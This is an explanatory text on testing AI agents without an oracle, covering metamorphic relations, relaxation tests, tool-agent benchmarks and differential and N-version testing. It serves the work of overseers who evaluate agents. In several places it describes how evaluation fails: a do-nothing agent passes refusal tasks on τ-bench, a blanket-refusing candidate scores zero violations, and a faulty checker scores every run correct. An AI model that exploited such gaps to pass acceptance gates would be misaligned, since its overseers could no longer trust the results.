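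The relation is much weaker when the new road should shorten the route. If the road between C and B were only 2 km long, the shortest distance would drop to 6 km. A planner that ignored the new road and still answered 10 km would pass.

### What a violation proves

*Datamorphic Testing* (2019) defines the relation so that any program that is correct on every input in a group satisfies it. So if the outputs violate a valid relation, at least one of them is wrong.

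The violation doesn't show which answer is wrong. In the road example, the first answer was right and the second was wrong. But the planner could also have gone from 10 km to 13 km if its first route had used a closed road and the shortest open route had been 13 km all along. Both answers could also be wrong.

The size of the mismatch sets a minimum for the error but no maximum. If two outputs should be equal but differ by g, at least one of them is off by g/2 or more. The same holds if a shortest distance rises by g when it should not. In the road example, at least one answer is therefore off by 1.5 km or more, but both could be off by hundreds of km. One violation also doesn't show whether the fault affects a single pair of towns or every trip.

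A valid relation is a partial oracle for a group of outputs, so a pass shows only that it held for the inputs tested.

### Errors that respect the relation

Comparing related outputs mainly misses errors that affect them all consistently, like the flipped sign. The extreme case is a program that always gives the same answer. Many metamorphic relations are invariance relations, which require the output to stay the same when the input changes in a certain way, and a constant answer satisfies all of them. A planner that answers "12 km" for every trip passes when the tester swaps the start and the destination. It also passes when the tester adds a road, because that test only requires that the distance not increase. A loan agent that refuses everyone passes the income test because it has no approvals to reverse.

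An overseer therefore can't treat fewer violations as proof of improvement. Suppose the incumbent loan agent violates the income relation in 3 of 100 pairs of applications, and the candidate refuses every applicant. The candidate has no violations but is useless to the bank. A few applications with known answers would expose it. For the planner, a different relation is enough. If it reports a 12 km route that passes through another town, the two parts should add up to 12 km, but it answers 12 km for each part, which makes 24 km.

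### Why different kinds of relation help

Each relation rules out some faulty programs, and a faulty program goes undetected only if it satisfies every relation on the inputs tested. The table shows the results of testing five faulty sine programs against three relations, using enough different angles.

| Faulty program | sin(π − x) = sin x | sin(−x) = −sin x | sin²x + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
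| Stops after two terms of the series | violates | passes | violates |
| Drops the minus sign from negative results | passes | violates | passes |
| Makes every result 10% too large | passes | passes | violates |
| Always returns 0 | passes | passes | violates |
| Flips every sign | passes | passes | passes |

Adding more relations of a similar kind may achieve little. For example, sin(x + 2π) = sin x follows from the first two relations in the table, so a program that satisfies those two for every angle must also satisfy this one. A different kind of relation, that the sine rises between 0 and π/2, catches the flipped sign.

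Even these four relations together do not define the sine, because another function also satisfies them. It equals √(2x/π) between 0 and π/2, and the first two relations determine its values at all other angles. At π/6 it gives 0.577, while the sine is 0.5. Chen, Kuo and colleagues note more generally that even a complete set of relations might not be equivalent to an oracle, because each relation is necessary for correctness but not sufficient.

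### How close a few relations come to an oracle

Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014) measured how much this weakness matters for ordinary programs in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* They generated 4,733 mutants from five Java programs of 153 to 929 lines. Each mutant is a copy of a program with one small planted fault, such as a changed arithmetic operator.

Computer science students with no practical testing experience proposed the relations. After three hours of training, each student worked alone on one or two programs, with 90 minutes per program. Nine to thirteen students worked on each program. Trainers discarded 11 invalid proposals and kept 99 distinct valid relations.

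The researchers compared the relations with two other ways of testing, using up to about 1,000 test inputs in each case. One detected only crashes. The other had a full oracle, because it compared each mutant's output with that of the original program. If c is the number of mutants detected by crashes alone, o the number detected with the oracle and m the number detected with the relations, the share of the gap that the relations close is

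M = (m − c) / (o − c).

| Program | Mutants | Valid relations | Average number of relations needed to close 90% of the gap | Share of the gap closed by all relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 698 | 16 | 5 | 96% |
| Automaton minimization | 1,660 | 16 | 4 | 103% |
| Multiple knapsack | 1,905 | 27 | 4 | 102% |
| Sparse matrix multiplication | 212 | 22 | 3 | 118% |
| Set cover | 258 | 18 | 6 | 100% |

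Values above 100% are possible because the follow-up inputs sometimes exposed faults that the oracle's test inputs missed. The relations also exposed three real faults in two of the original programs, and the researchers fixed these faults before the main experiment.

Of the 99 relations, 19 closed at least 90% of the gap on their own, but 14 closed less than 10%. Liu and colleagues conclude that three to six diverse relations can come close to an oracle, although that range comes from arbitrary selections. They tested diversity separately by asking four assessors to group similar relations. Relations chosen from different groups generally detected more faults than relations chosen at random, but the average gain was not statistically significant for two of the programs.

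These results are impressive for students with so little training, but the programs had clear specifications, and the researchers chose tasks that the students already understood. A small planted fault also tends to corrupt only some outputs, which makes it likely to break a relation. An agent that has misunderstood its whole task may be wrong more consistently, and the experiment provides little evidence about such errors.

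### Where relations come from

These relations usually come from a person who knows the subject, and which ones that person notices depends on how they think about it. Chen, Kuo and colleagues observe that someone who defines the sine by its series will easily see that sin(−x) = −sin x, but will struggle to derive sin(π − x) = sin x. The second rule is much easier to see from the geometry of a triangle.

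A simple relation can expose faults in a complex program. For example, if two source programs behave identically on an input, their compiled versions should too. Chen, Kuo and colleagues describe how Le and others deleted the statements that a C program didn't execute on a given input, compiled both versions and compared the results. This relation exposed more than 100 faults in two popular compilers.

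Software can also search for relations. *GENMORPH* (Ayerdi, Terragni and colleagues, 2023) starts with a Java method, runs it on many inputs and creates mutants of it. It then applies standard changes to the inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or reversing a list, and evolves relations that describe how the outputs should change. It favors relations that the original method satisfies and the mutants violate. For 18 of 23 methods, it found relations that detected more than 20% of the mutants, a fairly low threshold.

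This kind of search finds relations that describe what the program does, which may differ from what it should do. Ayerdi and colleagues acknowledge that a person may therefore have to check the relations. An overseer who derived relations from an incumbent agent this way would again be using the old version, including its faults, as the standard.

Language models can propose relations from code or written documents. *MR-Coupler* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) first looks for pairs of methods that belong together, such as one that encrypts a text and one that decrypts it. A language model then writes a test, for example one that checks that decrypting an encrypted text returns the original text. The system runs the test with more inputs on both the program and its mutants, and discards it if the mutants pass more often than the original program, because a valid relation should hold more often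 for the original program.

In trials on 100 methods with four language models, 5.5% to 14.2% of the tests that ran were false alarms, compared with 10.8% to 20.7% when the same models had no such help. The researchers counted a failure as a false alarm if it occurred on the latest version of the program, which they assumed to be correct. Two people also inspected 100 of the tests and judged 89 correct and 8 incorrect. They could not judge the other 3 because the subject was too specialized.

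With the best of the four models, the system found 22 of 50 real bugs, all of which human-written metamorphic tests had already exposed. Many of the missed bugs involved specialized rules that were not visible in the method's code. Without the filtering step, the system found 24 bugs, but the false-alarm rate rose from 5.5% to 9.4%. The filter can discard a good test because a correct relation will fail on a faulty program. None of the four models is among today's strongest, which may do better.

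Other studies report a similar mix of useful and wrong proposals. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews a trial on nine systems in which many of the relations ChatGPT suggested were vague, unjustifiable or incorrect. It also describes a later method that used self-checking and expert feedback to find all 44 relations experts had identified for a nuclear-safety program, plus 24 more.

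### How an invalid relation raises false alarms

In a simple example from Ayerdi and colleagues, a program computes kᵉ, and the invalid relation is that lowering the exponent by 1 always changes the result. A few runs might suggest this relation, but a correct program violates it when k is 1, because 1⁵ and 1⁴ are both 1. The valid relation is kᵉ = k · kᵉ⁻¹.

A relation often holds only under an unstated condition. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025) reports that ChatGPT suggested, among other rules for a shortest-path program, that the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A. This is true when all roads are two-way but can fail with one-way streets. The rule that adding a road cannot make a trip longer holds for distances but can fail for travel times, because a new road can draw so many drivers onto the same stretches that everyone's trip takes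 longer (Braess's paradox).

The income relation also has a hidden condition, because a bank may be right to suspect fraud and refuse an applicant who states an income implausibly high for their job. Natural language is particularly difficult because a small change in wording can change the meaning. Terragni reports that in one set of language-model tests, only about 62% of the 937 violations that people checked were real faults.

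An acceptance gate that enforces an invalid relation may reject a better candidate, just as a test based on the 387-point Breakout player would have failed the 507-point one. An overseer who is unsure whether a relation holds can investigate violations instead of automatically rejecting the candidates that produce them.

### Who can supply relations for a poorly understood task?

The trainers in Liu and colleagues' experiment could usually spot an invalid relation in less than a minute because they knew the specifications very well. The people who reviewed Daikon's suggestions did much worse. Reviewing proposed relations is easy only for someone who already understands what the program should do, and there may be no such person for a task learned by trial and error.

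An agent could propose its own relations, but these can reflect its misunderstandings, as its other tests can. Its proposals are more useful as suggestions for an outsider to check than as rules for the acceptance gate.

People can sometimes supply valid relations without knowing how to do the task well. Someone who has never played a game may know its rules and physics. A bank's managers may not know who will repay a loan, but they can decide that a higher income within a plausible range must never count against an applicant. That relation is valid because the bank requires it, whether or not it helps predict repayment.

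Knowing the rules of a game is still not enough to say which moves should match. Breakout is much the same game in a mirror, but a good player that moves right on one screen does not have to move left on the mirrored screen. For example, a player that escapes repeating loops by always aiming slightly to the right would violate this relation, and could play just as well as one that varied its aim. The symmetry guarantees only that the best achievable score is the same from both positions, and a tester cannot determine that score from a single move.

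## How can related situations be used to test an agent that acts over many steps?

A tester who cannot judge a single action can let the agent finish the run and check how it ends. A crash or a fall is easy to recognize even when nobody knows the best action at each step. But failure alone does not show that the agent chose badly. A walking robot may start a test so far off balance that no movement could keep it upright, and a car may start with a collision already certain. Before blaming the agent for a failure, the tester needs evidence that some other policy would have avoided it.

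Finding the best policy would show whether the tested policy could have done better, but that is usually much harder than testing. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) avoid that search in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* by running the same policy in two situations, the second of which they know to be no harder than the first. If the policy does worse in the second, it must have had a better option there.

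### Why failing the easier task reveals a fault

Let P(π, s) be the probability that policy π fails when it starts in situation s, and let P\*(s) be the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve from s. The policy is at fault in s if P(π, s) is greater than P\*(s). If P\*(s) is 1, failure is unavoidable, so no policy is at fault.

A relaxation is a change to a situation that makes the task no harder, such as removing an obstacle. In the exact definition, situation t relaxes situation s if, for every policy that starts in s, there is a policy for t that succeeds whenever the first one does, given the same chance events. The lowest achievable failure rate in t therefore cannot be higher than in s. The proof takes three steps:

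1. The tester finds that the policy fails more often in t than in s, so P(π, t) > P(π, s).
2. No policy can beat the best one, so P(π, s) ≥ P\*(s).
3. The task is no harder in t than in s, so P\*(s) ≥ P\*(t).

Together these give P(π, t) > P\*(t), which means that some policy fails less often in t.

Suppose a policy drives a simulated car along a highway and crashes in 10% of runs when there is an extra car on the road, but in 30% of runs without it (both rates are invented). On the emptier road, a second policy could make the decisions the first would have made with the extra car there, and it would crash at most 10% of the time. At least 20 of the 30 percentage points were therefore avoidable, and the other 10 may or may not have been.

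If the policy crashed more often in heavier traffic instead, the test would be inconclusive, because the policy might be driving badly or might just have a harder task.

The argument also depends on how the other cars behave. In the highway game that Eniser and colleagues built, the other cars keep a constant speed and never change lanes. On a real road, a driver behind might speed up into the gap, which could make the emptier road more dangerous.

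The tester has to estimate failure rates from repeated runs, and Eniser and colleagues used 50 runs per situation. If an easier and a harder situation both had a true failure rate of 30%, the harder one would show fewer crashes by luck nearly half the time. Their program compares each test situation with up to 500 harder ones, so it could easily find one that had fewer crashes by chance. An overseer should rerun any flagged pair with new random seeds before treating it as a fault.

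A version of the check that needs fewer runs fixes one seed and runs the policy once in each situation. If the policy survives with the extra car and crashes without it, some policy would have survived both. This is weaker evidence, because a sensible decision can turn out badly under one seed. For example, a driver who moves to the emptier lane may meet a car that is just entering it.

### The test in three games

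Eniser and colleagues tried the method on well-trained neural-network policies in three games. In Highway, they made the task easier by removing a car ahead and harder by adding one at a safe distance. In LunarLander, where a spacecraft must land on its legs, they lowered the ground to give it more time. In BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot crosses rough terrain, they made the terrain smoother or rougher.

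Only Highway was simple enough to compute which failures were avoidable. There, the relaxation method found an average of 553.2 faulty situations over eight repetitions, about 94% of the 588.7 found by a perfect oracle. With a single fixed seed, it found 71.2 of 79.8.

They also tried a rule that the policy should not change its decision when the situation becomes easier. This rule found only 40.3 of those 79.8 faults and raised false alarms, since a different decision can work just as well. Comparing how runs end avoids the problem with the mirrored Breakout player, which can play well without mirroring its moves.

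In LunarLander, a search from the situations in which the policy had crashed showed that at least half of the crashes were unavoidable, so a tester who counted every crash as a fault would have been wrong about the unavoidable ones.

Unavoidable crashes don't distort a comparison between two versions of an agent if both face the same situations, because the crashes count equally against both. But a testing program often creates situations by letting the current policy act for a while, as this one sometimes did. Each version then faces a different set of situations, and the share in which a crash is unavoidable can differ between versions.

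The relaxation should also be small. A policy that copes with heavy traffic will probably also cope with an empty road, so removing every car would expose few faults. Eniser and colleagues therefore changed one thing at a time, by a small amount. Even then, the method detects a fault only if the policy happens to do better in one of the harder situations.

### Letting a program work out which situation is easier

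A person chose the relaxations in those games, but Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues derive them automatically in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023). They work in classical planning, a branch of AI in which nothing happens by chance and a program has a complete description of the task, including the possible states, the goal, and each action's requirements, effects and cost. A policy is at fault in a state if its plan from there exceeds the lowest possible cost, or if it finds no plan where one exists.

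Let h\*(s) be the cost of the cheapest plan from state s. The method computes a number D(s, t) that satisfies

D(s, t) ≤ h\*(s) − h\*(t).

If D(s, t) is 2, the cost of reaching the goal is at least 2 lower from t than from s. If it is −3, the cost may be higher from t, but by at most 3. The program finds these numbers by splitting the description into small groups of variables, calculating a limit for each group and adding the limits.

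Now let c(s) be the cost of the policy's own plan from s. The cheapest plan from t can cost no more than c(s) − D(s, t), so the policy is at fault in t whenever

c(t) > c(s) − D(s, t).

Suppose a warehouse robot's plan costs 10 in a clear aisle and 18 when a box blocks the way, and D limits the extra cost from the box to 3. The blocked aisle then has a plan that costs 13 or less, so the robot is wasting at least 5. An ordinary relaxation could not have exposed this fault, because the robot did worse in the harder situation, as expected.

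Eisenhut and colleagues built two kinds of oracle from this rule. The first runs the policy on up to ten variants of the test state, each with one variable changed, and compares the costs. The second stores the lowest known cost for every state it has encountered and uses D to pass that information to related states. The table shows the share of test states in which each method proved a fault, for four of the nine planning domains.

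| Domain | Changing one variable | Remembering costs | Searching for a better plan | Remembering and searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 11.0% | 32.9% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Satellite | 42.7% | 52.7% | 54.5% | 58.1% |
| Storage | 10.8% | 3.8% | 32.6% | 32.6% |
| Transport | 25.0% | 27.5% | 35.3% | 35.4% |

Search alone found most of the faults that the combination found in these domains. Comparing states mainly helped by finding faults sooner. In three of the domains where search eventually found clearly more faults, it took over half an hour to overtake a version of the cost-remembering oracle that also ran a short search. An overseer who has to check many versions may prefer quick results to a complete list of faults.

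The method needs a full description of the task, which an agent learning by trial and error rarely has. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, need only a simulator and a reward they trust. They record an agent's behavior during safety tests, train a challenger on those records, and run both from the same starting point. If the challenger earns more reward, the agent could have done better. The best challengers exposed an average of 2,518 such cases in each of five simulated control tasks, though even tiny gains counted.

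A challenger's failure to win is weaker evidence that the agent is nearly optimal than He and colleagues suggest, because the challenger learns only from the agent's own records and may never see a better way to do the task. The comparison also requires that neither the agent nor its environment behaves randomly, since otherwise the challenger might win by luck.

### Thresholds learned from the present agent

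Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *MDPMORPH*, wanted relations that would apply to many learned policies without a person having to find relaxations for each task. They propose nine, of five kinds:

- After a slight change to the starting state, the agent's first action should stay nearly the same. Three relations cover random noise, a constant shift and a change of scale.
- After the same three kinds of change, the last few states of the run should be close to the original ones.
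- A longer run should earn clearly more reward than a shorter run from the same start.
- Two runs from the same start should pass through similar states.
- Two runs from the same start should earn similar rewards.

The relations depend on three assumptions. Small changes in a state or action must have limited effects on the next state and the reward. The agent must choose its action from the current state alone and always choose the same action in the same state. Any randomness must come from noise in the environment's response. A self-improving agent that stores lessons between runs breaks the second assumption unless the tester restores the same memory before each run.

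Relations that use words like "nearly" and "similar" need numeric thresholds before they can be tested. Li and colleagues start each threshold at zero and run the original agent on 4,000 test cases. They raise the threshold whenever the agent violates the relation and lower it slightly otherwise. They then check that the final thresholds still detect faults by testing mutants, which are copies of the agent with deliberately damaged neural networks.

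Because the procedure is designed so that the original agent raises no alarms, it treats whatever that agent does as correct. Suppose a walking robot tends to stumble, so that two runs from almost the same start can end 4 meters apart. Training will raise the threshold above 4 meters, and a later version with the same stumble will pass. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict the learned thresholds to regression testing.

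They then tested the relations on 80 new mutants in each of three environments: LunarLander, BipedalWalker and CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole. On average, a single relation detected 73% of the mutants in CartPole, 93% in LunarLander, 87% in BipedalWalker and 84% overall. At least one relation detected every mutant.

Those rates are weak evidence about subtle regressions, because most of the damage was severe. The original agents completed 90% to 96% of their tasks, while at least half of the mutants in CartPole and BipedalWalker completed none, so counting successes would have caught those mutants. The relations also flagged the nine mutants, out of 240, that did at least as well as the original agent. A flag therefore shows only that behavior has changed, and an overseer who rejected every flagged candidate would reject some improvements.

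The relation about first actions has a further weakness when an agent has only a few possible actions. In CartPole, the agent can push the cart left or right. Unless it makes the same first push from every start, there must be a point where it switches, and two almost identical starts on either side of that point will get different pushes, which violates the relation. Random tests may miss this point, but a thorough search could find it and raise a false alarm about a good policy.

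Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, treat relations between actions as hypotheses to test. Their program extracts rules from a policy's behavior, such as moving north toward a pellet in Pac-Man, and extends them to similar situations using relations supplied by a person. It then forces the policy to follow each extended rule. If the reward rises, the policy had failed to apply a useful behavior it already showed elsewhere. If the reward doesn't rise, the tester has no reason to fault the policy for breaking the rule. This protects against invalid relations only where the reward is trustworthy.

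### Why fewer violations can mean a worse agent

A relaxation test reports a violation only when the policy does better in the harder situation than in the easier one. A policy that fails everywhere therefore produces no violations, and neither does a loan agent that refuses everyone. But for an agent that acts over many steps, the violation count can also miss ordinary regressions.

In this invented example, an overseer tests four versions of a warehouse robot on 100 pairs of situations. In each pair, the robot makes the same delivery with and without a pallet in the aisle. Nothing happens by chance, and removing the pallet never makes the delivery harder. A violation is a pair in which the robot succeeds with the pallet and fails without it.

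| Result | Incumbent | Broken candidate | Weaker candidate | Better candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in both situations | 60 | 0 | 30 | 80 |
| Succeeds only without the pallet | 25 | 0 | 28 | 8 |
| Succeeds only with the pallet (violation) | 5 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Fails in both situations | 10 | 100 | 40 | 4 |
| Total successes without the pallet | 85 | 0 | 58 | 88 |
| Total successes with the pallet | 65 | 0 | 32 | 88 |

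An overseer who ranked the versions by violations would put the broken candidate first and the better one last. The weaker candidate would also appear to improve on the incumbent, although it makes far fewer deliveries in both situations.

This happens because a violation requires a success in the harder situation. The weaker candidate succeeded with the pallet only 32 times, so at most 32 pairs could have exposed a violation, compared with 88 for the better candidate. Dividing violations by successes with the pallet does not correct the ranking. The resulting rates are 7.7% for the incumbent, 6.3% for the weaker candidate and 9.1% for the better one. The broken candidate has no rate because it never succeeded with the pallet.

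The overseer should therefore record the result in both situations of every pair, along with the starting states and seeds needed to run the same tests on each version. The totals show whether the agent completes more or fewer tasks than before, and the individual pairs show which tasks it can no longer complete. The overseer should also record any graded result, such as a cost or a delivery time, because an agent can become much slower without failing more often.

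Violations are still useful for finding faults. The better candidate's eight violations don't justify keeping the incumbent, but each is a delivery that some policy could have completed, so a developer can investigate eight specific failures.

### Agents that use tools

An agent that books flights or handles returns should be judged by the state in which it leaves the records. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) applies metamorphic relations to these end states. The tester rewords a request without changing its meaning, for example by using synonyms, reordering the conditions or writing the date differently. The agent may take different steps, but it should still reach the same end state.

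In one of Gupta's tasks, the agent has to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris. The database contains one flight at 500 and another at 300. If the agent books different flights for two wordings of the same request, at least one booking is wrong, and a tester can tell this without checking prices. If the agent books the 500 flight both times, the relation holds and the mistake goes unnoticed.

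The experiments covered 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) with the original wording, and in 141 of 160 (88.1%) with heavier rewording, which could include irrelevant details and corrections partway through. Half of the runs also included simulated tool failures such as timeouts. GPT-4o did about equally well. Both models are old, and the results may not apply to current ones.

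Gupta wrote a program for each task to check whether the end state was correct, so these figures measure how sensitive the agents were to wording, not how many mistakes a tester would find by comparing end states without such a program. That comparison could also raise false alarms, for example when two flights have the same price or a rewording changes the request.

Testers can vary more than the wording. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) changes an agent's tools while preserving what it can do with them, across 1,588 tasks in 42 domains. Zheng and colleagues' method, for agents that act in a physical or simulated space, looks for tasks that the agent completed inefficiently. It reports a fault when a related scenario leads to a more efficient route than the agent's original plan, so an agent can reach its goal and still fail the test, as in Eisenhut and colleagues' work.

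### When the end state misleads

Comparing end states works only if the check is correct. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that τ-bench, a widely used benchmark for customer-service agents, compares the final database with a target state. In some tasks the agent should refuse the request and leave the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing can pass them without reading the request.

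*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an empty run satisfies 5 of 115 retail tasks. The do-nothing agent would also pass every rewording test, because it leaves the database unchanged however the customer phrases the request.

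The checking program can also have faults. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, examined 4,320 recorded runs on τ-bench's retail tasks. The benchmark's scoring function worked out the target state by carrying out the correct actions in the same database the agent had used, and it never restored the agent's version. This did no harm in the benchmark's own software, which used the score immediately. But Chen's software scored each run again afterwards, so it compared the correct answer with itself.

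The measured success rate was 94.3%, but it fell to 65.5% when Chen replayed the recorded actions in a clean database. The drop varied by agent. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 33.6 percentage points and fell from first to third of four, while Qwen3.7-Plus lost 24.5 and rose to first. An overseer relying on the original scores could therefore have preferred the worse agent.

Chen recommends testing the checker on runs with known answers. A run that does nothing should fail on a task that requires a change, and the reference solution should pass. These tests take little effort, and the first would have exposed the fault. They are especially useful for an overseer who relies on relations between runs, because a checker that passes everything produces no violations of those relations.

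### Knowing what failure is and which task is easier

All of these methods need a way to recognize a bad result. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* takes the failure condition as given, and in its three games that condition is a crash. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that oracles for learned policies often rely on a stated criterion of unwanted behavior, such as breaking a safety rule. Relaxations help a tester decide whether the agent could have avoided such a failure, but they cannot reveal a kind of harm that nobody has defined.

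The tester also has to know how the situations are related, such as which one is easier in a relaxation, or that both versions of a reworded request mean the same thing. Software can run the tests, but a person usually has to make this judgment. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that lets a tester change a simulated environment before or after each step and record what the agent does. The tester still has to supply the relaxations.

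Gross and colleagues tried Eniser's method on a CartPole policy, treating a smaller tilt of the pole as easier. They found more than 100 cases in which the policy balanced a pole with a larger tilt but dropped one with a smaller tilt. However, a smaller tilt can be harder if the pole is already swinging. A pole that leans right while swinging left may come upright by itself, whereas the same swing from an upright start will tip it over to the left unless the cart corrects it. In a deterministic test, dropping the pole from the smaller tilt still proves a fault if some policy could have balanced it from there. When the ordering is in doubt, the tester has to establish separately that such a policy exists.

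We can sometimes tell that one situation is at least as easy as another without knowing how to play well. In Breakout, an extra life cannot lower the best achievable score, because the same moves would earn at least as many points before the extra life came into use. If a player scores less with four lives than with three under the same chance events, it could have scored more with four. But a player that ignores the number of lives will always pass this test, however badly it plays. It is much less clear whether one arrangement of bricks is easier than another, or whether a slower ball helps a player that must also finish within a time limit.

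If the bank's loan agent turns down someone who would have repaid, no crash or wrong database entry reveals the mistake.

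## What can be learned by comparing one version with another?

A bank with two versions of a loan agent can run both on the same applications and look at the cases where their decisions differ. Software testers call this differential testing. The bank doesn't need to know the right decision, or how decisions on different applications should relate, because it compares two decisions on the same application. If only one decision is acceptable and the versions disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The test doesn't show which one, and versions that agree may both be wrong.

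### From pseudo-oracles to compilers

In 1981, Martin Davis and Elaine Weyuker described a way to test programs that have no practical oracle. A second team writes its own program for the same specification, and testers compare the outputs. Davis and Weyuker called the second program a pseudo-oracle because it supplies an answer for comparison but may be wrong. *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (Patel and Hierons, 2018) explains that the two programs need only some functions in common. The method also suits programs written to discover something new, because the second program works out its own answer.

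Writing a second program just to test the first takes a lot of work, but people who test compilers can often skip that step. A compiler translates source code into instructions a computer can run, and many companies and volunteer groups have written one for the C language. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how testers at the computer maker Digital gave the same randomly generated C programs to several compilers and examined the few cases where the results differed. One compiler crashed on the number 1E1000, and another rejected the valid expression 1==1==1.

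False alarms were a problem from the start. The C standard leaves some behavior up to the compiler, so the same program can print different results when built with two correct compilers. When McKeeman's system found a difference, it reran the test with extra checks and discarded the test if its program had broken the rules of C.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs for testing compilers. Csmith ensures that each program has only one correct result by avoiding 191 kinds of undefined behavior and 52 kinds of unspecified behavior. When three or more compilers are compared, the researchers presume that the majority result is correct. In three years Csmith exposed more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler the researchers tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated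 others.

Some of these bugs were regressions. The GCC compiler that came with one release of Ubuntu Linux mistranslated a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so it returned true. Ubuntu's developers had heavily modified that version of GCC, and the original translated the function correctly.

Yang and colleagues also ran a million random programs through ten successive versions of the LLVM compiler. The share compiled incorrectly rose from 0.17% in version 2.2 to 7.5% in version 2.4, then fell to 0.0002% by version 2.8. They couldn't tell how many separate bugs caused these failures, so one common bug might explain most of the increase.

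A low rate can also mean that the test generator has found everything it can, even though bugs remain. Csmith eventually stopped exposing bugs in the GCC and LLVM versions of the time, but other methods later found many more. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) attribute this to biases in Csmith that kept it from exercising some parts of the compilers.

### When two versions make the same mistake

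Suppose two versions each answer 10% of yes-or-no questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of questions. If the errors are correlated, the chance that both are wrong is

p² + φp(1 − p),

where p is each version's error rate and φ is the correlation, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the versions fail on exactly the same questions.

| Correlation φ | Both wrong | Versions disagree | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
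|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% |

If the versions' errors have a correlation of 0.5, an answer they agree on is five times as likely to be wrong as it would be if their errors were independent. The versions also disagree half as often, which may look reassuring even though their disagreements expose only 45% of each version's errors, down from 90%. With more than two possible answers, two wrong versions might still differ, so a match is stronger evidence that the answer is right, unless the versions tend to choose the same wrong answer.

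Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result for a Csmith program. They suggest this is because most compiler bugs occur while a compiler works on its own internal form of the program, and those forms vary widely between compilers. Errors in other kinds of programs have been less independent.

### The 1986 experiment

Engineers once hoped to make critical software more reliable by running several independently written versions and taking a majority vote, a method known as N-version programming. The calculated benefit depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

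Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. They worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

Each of the 27 programs was very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced only about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

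About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. For example, a program could decide whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them was 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. The shared faults affected programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and when they asked the students which parts were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

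Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Across a million inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

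Using different tools did not reliably produce different mistakes. Both programs failed at least once in 158 pairs of programs by different agents, and in 87 of these pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs needed the smallest circle that encloses three points but computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote. However, one very poor program accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and the other two programs in a group can usually outvote it. Of the 11,844 groups with no failures, 10,296 contain at least two programs that never failed on their own, so no mistake by the third could have changed the result. The worst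 groups failed 419 times because at least two of their programs failed on the same inputs.

### Correlated errors among language models

Language models share mistakes outside programming too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

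Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by estimating from other models how strongly each question leads models to the same wrong answer. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and measured shared errors on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. Pairs of models whose ordinary writing had the most similar structure averaged 0.167, and the least similar pairs averaged 0.086. Choosing dissimilar models may therefore reduce shared errors considerably, but even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

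The correction helps explain why models agree. It matters less to an overseer, because a shared wrong answer will mislead them whether it comes from similar training or a tempting option.

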